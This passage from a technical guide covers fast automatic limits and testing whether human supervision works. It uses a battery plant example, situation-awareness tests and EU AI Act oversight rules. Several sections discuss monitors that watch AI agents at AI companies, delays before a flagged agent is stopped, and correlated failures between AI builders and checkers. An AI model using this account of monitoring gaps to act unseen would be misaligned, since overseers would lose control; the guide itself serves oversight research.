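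cost = false trips × $20,000 + 0.5 × share of faults missed × $5 million

| Window | False trips a year | Latest disconnection | Faults missed | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 61,000 | 5.6 s | 0% | $1.2 billion |
| 2 s | 59 | 7.0 s | 0% | $1.2 million |
| 2.5 s | 2 | 7.7 s | 0% | $41,000 |
| 3 s | 0.08 | 8.4 s | 13% | $330,000 |
| 4 s | 0.0001 | 9.7 s | 43% | $1.1 million |

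With the one-second window, the plant would trip every nine minutes and could not operate, so the $1.2 billion only shows how bad the setting is. If there were no trip and the supervisor never reacted in time, the expected damage would be $2.5 million a year.

The 2.5-second window is the cheapest in the table, but the owner can do better by also changing the threshold. The swing doubles every 1.2 seconds, so a higher threshold delays the trip only slightly. A one-second window with a 2 MW threshold always disconnects the plant within 6.8 seconds, and the formula predicts less than one false trip in 2,000 years. This setting would also miss fewer of the faults that grow twice as fast, about 15% compared with 63% for the 2.5-second window with a 1 MW threshold.

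The figure of 2,000 years is unreliable because the formula covers only random variation. A sudden 20 MW change in the plant's output contains a wide range of frequencies, and in a one-second window it can look like a 4.1 Hz swing of up to 3.1 MW. The trip could avoid this by subtracting the requested power from the reading. It should then get the requested power directly from the supervisor's panel, because a faulty controller might report the wrong value.

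The cost estimate also leaves out how people respond to false trips. If the plant stops for no reason twice a month, staff may raise the threshold or bypass the trip, and the plant may then keep running during the next real fault.

### When the limit does the damage

Limits that protect one machine can endanger the system around it. Suppose fifty battery plants use identical trip limits and a disturbance elsewhere makes the grid oscillate at about 4 Hz. All fifty might disconnect in the same second, removing 2,000 MW of supply just when the grid needs it. In the Iberian blackout, plants that disconnected to protect themselves raised the voltage for those still connected.

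Staggered settings reduce this risk. Some plants can disconnect at a lower threshold than others, and each can try a milder step first, such as making its corrections gentler. If the early steps stop the swing, the remaining plants stay connected. But staggering takes time, and a plant whose trip takes up to 6.8 seconds can wait only another 1.2 seconds before the damage occurs. The grid operator has to coordinate the settings, because the owner of one plant can't stagger them alone.

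Markets may need the opposite arrangement, with linked markets halted together, because a halt in one leaves traders free to sell in another. Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for a more standardised system of brief halts, or "deep breath mechanisms". The designer has to know whether stopping one part will move activity elsewhere or disturb the other parts.

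Stopping can also be dangerous for the machine itself. An aircraft can't simply switch off its flight controls, and a trading firm that cancels all its orders may be left with positions it meant to balance. The European rules therefore require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, recommends gradual procedures in its guidance on the kill function, but insists that a single decision be enough to withdraw every order.

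Before installing a limit, the owner should choose the state the machine will enter when it reaches that limit. The battery plant could first switch to a simple controller that holds the power constant and ignores the grid measurements. This breaks the loop that feeds the swing while the plant keeps supplying 40 MW. If the swing continues, the fault lies elsewhere in the plant, and the trip disconnects the plant. The simple controller needs as much maintenance as the main one. Knight's staff in effect fell back to an older version of their software, which was the source of the trouble.

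A limit that acts within a second is also too fast for people to supervise. But the trip does much less than the controller, because it can only leave the battery plant connected or disconnect it. Engineers can examine both outcomes beforehand, and people can study each trip afterwards.

This argument fails if the limit can also restart the plant. A trip that disconnects the plant and reconnects it once the swing has stopped may start the swing again, and the repeated switching becomes a new fast loop. The plant should therefore stay disconnected until a person restarts it. A timed pause ends by itself, so it needs a maximum number of repeats, after which only a person can end the pause.

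The trip must also detect faults that mislead the controller. Suppose the two share a power sensor, and that sensor causes 20% of faults. If the trip misses all of those and 1% of the rest, it misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8% of faults overall. Giving the trip its own sensor would reduce this to about 1%, unless the two sensors share a clock, a power supply or a software error.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this kind of dependence in software that AI models write and check. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, and the battery trip with the shared sensor would score about 21. Two AI models from different companies may still score well above 1 because they learned from much of the same public code. Ghanem presents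 it as a hypothesis that building, defending and testing models all fail together, since nobody has yet measured this across all three roles.

### The argument from competition

Slowing a loop down may be too risky when an opponent doesn't slow theirs. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that if one side lets machines decide and the other waits for a person, the slower side may lose before its reviewer has finished. Its main example is cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The clock's maintainers project that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

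The piece objects mainly to reviewers who approve decisions they have no time or ability to check, because their approval slows the system without making it safer. It does not recommend autonomy everywhere. It proposes either slowing or narrowing the system until a person can really review it, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

There is good evidence that machines can do part of this work alone. Ghanem reports that in the final of a 2025 US government competition that banned human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. A defender who uses such a system without review gains speed but must accept its incorrect repairs.

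How much the gain matters depends on how soon attacks begin. Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to review a software repair. If attacks begin a day after disclosure, the review uses less than 1% of the available time, and the defender would gain more by testing and installing the repair faster. If they begin after an hour, the review uses 17%, and if they begin after a minute, it takes ten times as long as the defender has. The Zero Day Clock measures the time to the first attack anywhere, so a particular organisation will often have longer.

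Even a very short time budget doesn't require full autonomy if a reversible action can extend it. A defensive program could disconnect a suspicious computer from the network within a second and let a person decide whether to erase it. If the alarm was false, the user loses a little time before someone reconnects the computer, whereas erasing it would have destroyed any data that wasn't backed up. The Cipher Brief calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, and contained effects from uncontained ones. Ghanem bases the degree of autonomy on consequence, reversibility, urgency, how easily someone can verify the action, and how exposed the system is to an adversary.

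Reversing an action on a machine may not undo its effects on the people who depend on the machine. Reconnecting a hospital computer takes seconds, but a patient may have been harmed while it was offline. An attacker can also make healthy computers look infected so that the program disconnects them. The program therefore needs its own exposure limit, such as a maximum number of computers it may isolate in ten minutes, and a list of computers it must never isolate without approval.

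Military defence is harder because waiting and firing can both do irreversible harm. A missile battery that waits for a person may fail to stop an incoming missile, which keeps moving during any pause. But firing automatically may destroy a friendly aircraft, as happened when the Patriot crews accepted a false classification. Commanders can decide beforehand where, when and against which kinds of target a battery may fire by itself, and withdraw that permission when circumstances change.

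The comparison of expected losses applies here too, although people will disagree about how to weigh them. Suppose a battery in automatic mode would wrongly fire on one in 10,000 friendly flights. That is an average of one wrongful firing in almost three years with 10 friendly flights a day, but one every ten days with 1,000. The same setting could therefore be defensible under heavy missile attack and indefensible a week later, when the missiles have stopped and many friendly aircraft are flying.

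## Test whether the supervision works

The delays, sampling rates and workloads worked out so far are estimates. An owner can check them by causing a fault on purpose and recording what the supervisor does. Such a test is needed because an operator's presence at the panel doesn't prove oversight, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns. The paper treats the ability to supervise as a property of the operator and the system together, so tests of the machine alone can't establish it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For the battery plant, that means counting the faults that the supervisor stops before they do damage.

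An audit can follow this order:

1. Trace one event from the sensor to the screen, with a timestamp at each stage.
2. Inject known fast faults, mixed with harmless events.
3. Stop the simulation at random moments and ask what the supervisor believes.
4. In separate runs, measure the time to the correct action.
5. Repeat those runs under a normal workload and without warning.

The early steps take little effort and can save the owner from running the later ones needlessly. If the swing never appears on the screen, the owner should fix the screen before testing anyone's response to it.

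### Trace an event to the screen

An engineer feeds a sudden change into the power sensor and records when it reaches the controller, the server and the screen. If the devices' clocks disagree by half a second, a reading may seem to arrive before it was sent. Filming the screen beside a lamp wired to the test signal avoids this problem, and at 240 frames a second the film shows the delay between the signal and the screen to within about 4 ms.

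The engineer should repeat the trace for at least twenty changes started at random moments, because the delay depends on when each change falls in the screen's two-second cycle, and note the longest delay as well as the average. The same method measures the delay in the other direction, from pressing the stop button to the moment the power reaches zero. A sudden change tests only the delay. To test sampling, averaging and filtering, the engineer has to feed in a 4.1 Hz swing and compare its size and frequency at each stage to find where it disappears.

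### Inject faults

Test faults are safest in a simulator. On the running plant, an instructor can add a false swing to a copy of the measurements that feeds only the supervisor's screen, while the controller and the automatic trip keep using the real ones. The false swing has to be added before the screen takes its two-second readings, or the test will skip the step most likely to hide the swing. The instructor also needs a way to end the exercise at once if a real fault occurs.

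The faults should vary in size, speed and starting time, and the supervisor should not already know them. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) describes a planned simulator study that would put private pilots through a re-creation of the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. A second study, with airline pilots, needed new scenarios because airline pilots usually know the major accidents and their causes.

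The test should also include harmless events, such as a large but legitimate change in the power target. Without them, a supervisor who pressed the stop button whenever anything changed would get a perfect score.

### Ask what the supervisor believes

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation. A computer checks the answers against the recorded state of the system and calculates the percentage correct, usually separately for each of Endsley's three levels. The version for airline pilots that Kaber describes had about 45 questions to choose from: 20 on perception, 16 on understanding and 9 on foresight.

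For the battery plant, a tester might ask:

- Perception: what is the plant's power, to within 2 MW?
- Understanding: is the power following its target?
- Foresight: at the present rate, will the battery run out within an hour?

A supervisor who usually gets the first question right and the second wrong can read the screen but not interpret it. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that questions should be clear, relevant to the task and easy to mark right or wrong.

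In the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the tester asks questions one at a time while the task continues and the displays stay visible. People may put off a question until they are ready for it. The tester scores both accuracy and response time, on the assumption that people who understand the situation will answer sooner. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes how to write such questions by breaking the job into steps, marking each step as perception, understanding or foresight, and making sure the questions cover them all.

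*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring awareness. SAGAT had the most evidence supporting it. It detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM's rate was 64%. These percentages may be too high for both methods, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, also wrote one of the main comparisons of the two, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021).

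The evidence also concerns differences between groups or displays. In one study of nursing students, answers to different SAGAT questions were only poorly to moderately consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha from 0.37 to 0.72). An owner can therefore be more confident using SAGAT to choose between two screens than to decide whether a particular supervisor is fit for the job.

Critics object that a freeze interrupts the supervisor's thinking, and that a question about the gap between power and target prompts the supervisor to watch that gap from then on. Some of the reviews that Moens and colleagues cover report that freezes may harm performance and alter awareness, while others found no effect. One review found that SPAM harmed performance or workload in six of 15 studies and SAGAT in none of 11, but a study in construction found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT.

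An owner can avoid most of the problem by using freezes in some runs and uninterrupted faults in others. Only the freeze is practical for the battery swing, because a live question takes several seconds to ask and answer, and the fault is over by then. Live questions suit slower harms, such as a battery running down.

Asking supervisors to rate their own awareness is easier than testing it but much less useful. Moens and colleagues report that such ratings mostly don't correlate with test scores and seem to reflect confidence and workload. Eye tracking can show whether the supervisor looked at the panel but not whether they understood it. A good awareness score also can't replace a test of what the supervisor does, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

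### Find where the faults get lost

Five measures cover the path from fault to response:

- **Visible:** the share of injected faults that an expert, studying a recording of the screen without time pressure, can tell from normal operation before the damage occurs.
- **Noticed:** the share that the supervisor reports or reacts to.
- **Understood:** the share for which the supervisor can say what is wrong.
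- **Stopped in time:** the share that the supervisor ends within the time budget, counted from the start of the fault.
- **False interventions:** the share of harmless events in which the supervisor stops the plant.

Suppose the battery plant's owner runs 59 trials with each of three arrangements. The first uses the existing screen, and the second adds an alarm that uses the controller's own measurements. The third uses only the existing screen, but a faulty controller empties the battery over two hours. The table shows invented results. Each row counts only the faults that got through the row above.

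| | Swing, existing screen | Swing, fast alarm | Battery running down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Visible | 8 | 59 | 59 |
| Noticed | 2 | 58 | 59 |
| Understood | 0 | 56 | 59 |
| Stopped in time | 0 | 48 | 59 |
| Success rate | 0% | 81% | 100% |
| False interventions in 59 harmless events | 1 | 7 | 0 |

With the existing screen, most faults are lost before the supervisor gets involved, so training supervisors would not help. With the alarm, supervisors understand nearly every fault but respond too late to eight of the 56, a problem an automatic trip solves. The alarm also leads to seven unnecessary shutdowns. An owner who recorded only the success rates would know that the first two arrangements fail but not what to change.

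### How many trials are enough

The third arrangement worked every time, but a short run of successes proves little. If a supervisor's true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To claim a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the owner needs enough trials that a supervisor with a rate of exactly 95% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

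The owner therefore needs 59 trials without a failure. Ten successes out of ten would support a claim of only about 74%.

A test that allows no failures is also hard for good supervisors to pass. The table shows how many trials are needed to support the same claim if the owner allows some failures, and how often a supervisor with a true success rate of 98% would pass.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 98% supervisor passes |
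|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The owner has to choose the number of trials before testing starts. Adding trials after a failure until the total looks acceptable makes the claim stronger than the evidence supports.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with one person aren't. If each supervisor faces m faults and r is the correlation between one person's results, n trials give roughly as much information as n/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. Ten supervisors with six faults each give 60 trials, but with r = 0.2 those are equivalent to only about 30 independent trials. For the same total number of trials, more supervisors with fewer faults each would give better evidence.

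The claim also applies only to the kinds of fault tested, and it can go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent that keeps a memory isn't the same test subject from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. The battery plant needs new trials after a change to its controller, its screen or the number of panels each supervisor watches.

### Test without warning

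A supervisor who knows when a test starts will be watching the panel at that time. The final runs should take place at times the supervisor can't predict, during ordinary shifts with the usual phone calls and other panels.

Other industries do this routinely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites two American examples. Airport security inserts images of fake weapons into the live X-rays that screeners check, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

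They note that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in real life, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Frequent tests inflate the result further. If the battery plant has one serious fault in two years and the owner injects one a month, the supervisor sees 24 injected faults for every real one and expects trouble far more often than the plant alone would justify. This helps as long as the tests continue, because the supervisor will be used to looking when the real fault occurs. But if the owner tests for a year, records a good result and stops, that result will probably overstate how well the supervisor catches later faults.

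At one fault a month, 59 trials in a single control room would take almost five years, so most of the evidence has to come from the simulator, with the unannounced trials as a check. If supervisors catch 95% of faults in the simulator but miss four of the first ten on shift, the simulator result doesn't hold in the control room.

### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo and colleagues published their report in November 2026 and propose a similar pair of tests for AI companies, whose AI agents now do much of the companies' own research. Automatic monitors watch the agents and flag suspicious behaviour, and people review some of the flags. The first measure is the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. The second, time-to-review-and-patch, is the sum of three delays:

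1. from the agent's action to the monitor's flag
2. from the flag to the start of a person's review
3. from the review to an effective remedy

In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Someone stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. That last interval made up almost 90% of the total, so a company that advertised an 18-minute response would have left out most of the delay. An agent that acted every five seconds could have taken about 2,000 actions before the run stopped.

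Typical review times are a poor measure of this kind of risk. Suppose a company deals with 90 flags in 10 minutes each and another ten in 20 hours each. The median is 10 minutes, but an agent could do harm for 15 hours in total during the quick cases and 200 hours during the slow ones, which is 93% of the total. If harm becomes permanent after an hour, the company is too late in one case in ten. It would still easily pass the test Ghanem suggests, which compares the median review time with the time available for a decision.

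A single incident can also set off many flags at once. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records a week. At that rate, 5,000 flags from one incident would take 100 weeks to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could review them faster in an emergency.

It would be useful to report the share of cases resolved within the time budget, the time by which 99% were resolved, and the age of the oldest open case. Averages that include only closed cases leave out the ones that have waited longest. All of these figures miss flaws that no monitor flags, so the test also needs planted flaws. Apollo has tested automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but according to the report, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

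### What EU law asks for

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
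- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

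These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

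If the battery plant's controller counted as high-risk, its owner could prepare an impressive file:

| Requirement | What the owner can show | What a test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for anomalies | A power reading every 2 seconds | The swing looks like a slow drift |
| Awareness of automation bias | Signed training records | Supervisors trust the controller and don't check the independent meter |
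| Ability to override | A control for the power target | Changing the target doesn't stop the swing |
| Stop button | A switch that works in 0.1 seconds | Supervisors press it after the damage |
| Logs | Two-second values, kept for a year | Nobody can find the swing in them |

A regulator could still object, because the article says "effectively overseen", and a plant whose supervisors stop none of 59 faults hardly meets that description. But the article sets no response time, success rate or test, whereas the US rule for supervised weapons at least implies a deadline. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. The battery plant's owner could supply the first three even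 if the supervisors never stopped a swing.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) comes closer to a test. This guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopts four conditions for effective oversight. Operators need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The guidance also recommends enough time for review, regular outside audits, and "awareness checkpoints" such as simulated anomalies or short questions during work.

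One of its cases shows how the third condition can fail on its own. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they were overworked and poorly trained, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. Testing the advisers' eyesight or reaction time would not have revealed this problem, so an audit should also ask supervisors what happened to the last person who overrode the system. The guidance doesn't claim to interpret the law, and it mostly concerns decisions about individuals, such as benefits and loans, where a review can take minutes.

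### Signs of nominal supervision

An auditor who can't run trials can still check the records for signs that the supervision is only nominal, though each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| People approve items faster than they could read them | They studied the case earlier, or the item is routine and easy to recognise | Plant a few wrong items that look routine |
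| Nobody has intervened for a long time | Nothing needed it | Compare with the machine's measured error rate |
| Logs are coarser than the control period | The only serious harm is slow, or a full record exists elsewhere | List the harms and check which ones the log could show |
| Nobody has ever used the stop control | Stopping is costly, and the staff practise on a simulator | Use the real control during a planned shutdown |

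It is easy to check whether reviewers had time to read what they approved. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 600-word plan from an AI agent takes two and a half minutes. At that speed, a reviewer who approves forty such plans in ten minutes has read at most a tenth of the text. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at trends too, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers' growing skill could explain the first pattern but explains the second less well.

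What a lack of interventions says about a supervisor depends on how often there is something to correct. *Flow-by-Flow* cites AI-written clinical summaries that contained invented material in 1.47% of cases. In 500 cases, a reviewer should find about seven, and the chance of there being none is less than one in a thousand, so a reviewer who corrected nothing has almost certainly missed something. The battery plant has one serious fault every two years on average, so the chance of a year without any is 61%, and a year without interventions is no evidence against the supervisor.

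High agreement with a machine is just as ambiguous. The EDPS reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. If the system was right in 95% of cases, the officers could have rejected only its wrong recommendations, or they could have used no judgement at all. An auditor can tell which only by checking whether the officers departed from the system in the cases where it was wrong. Both the EDPS and Ghanem suggest having people record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, so that the auditor can compare the two.
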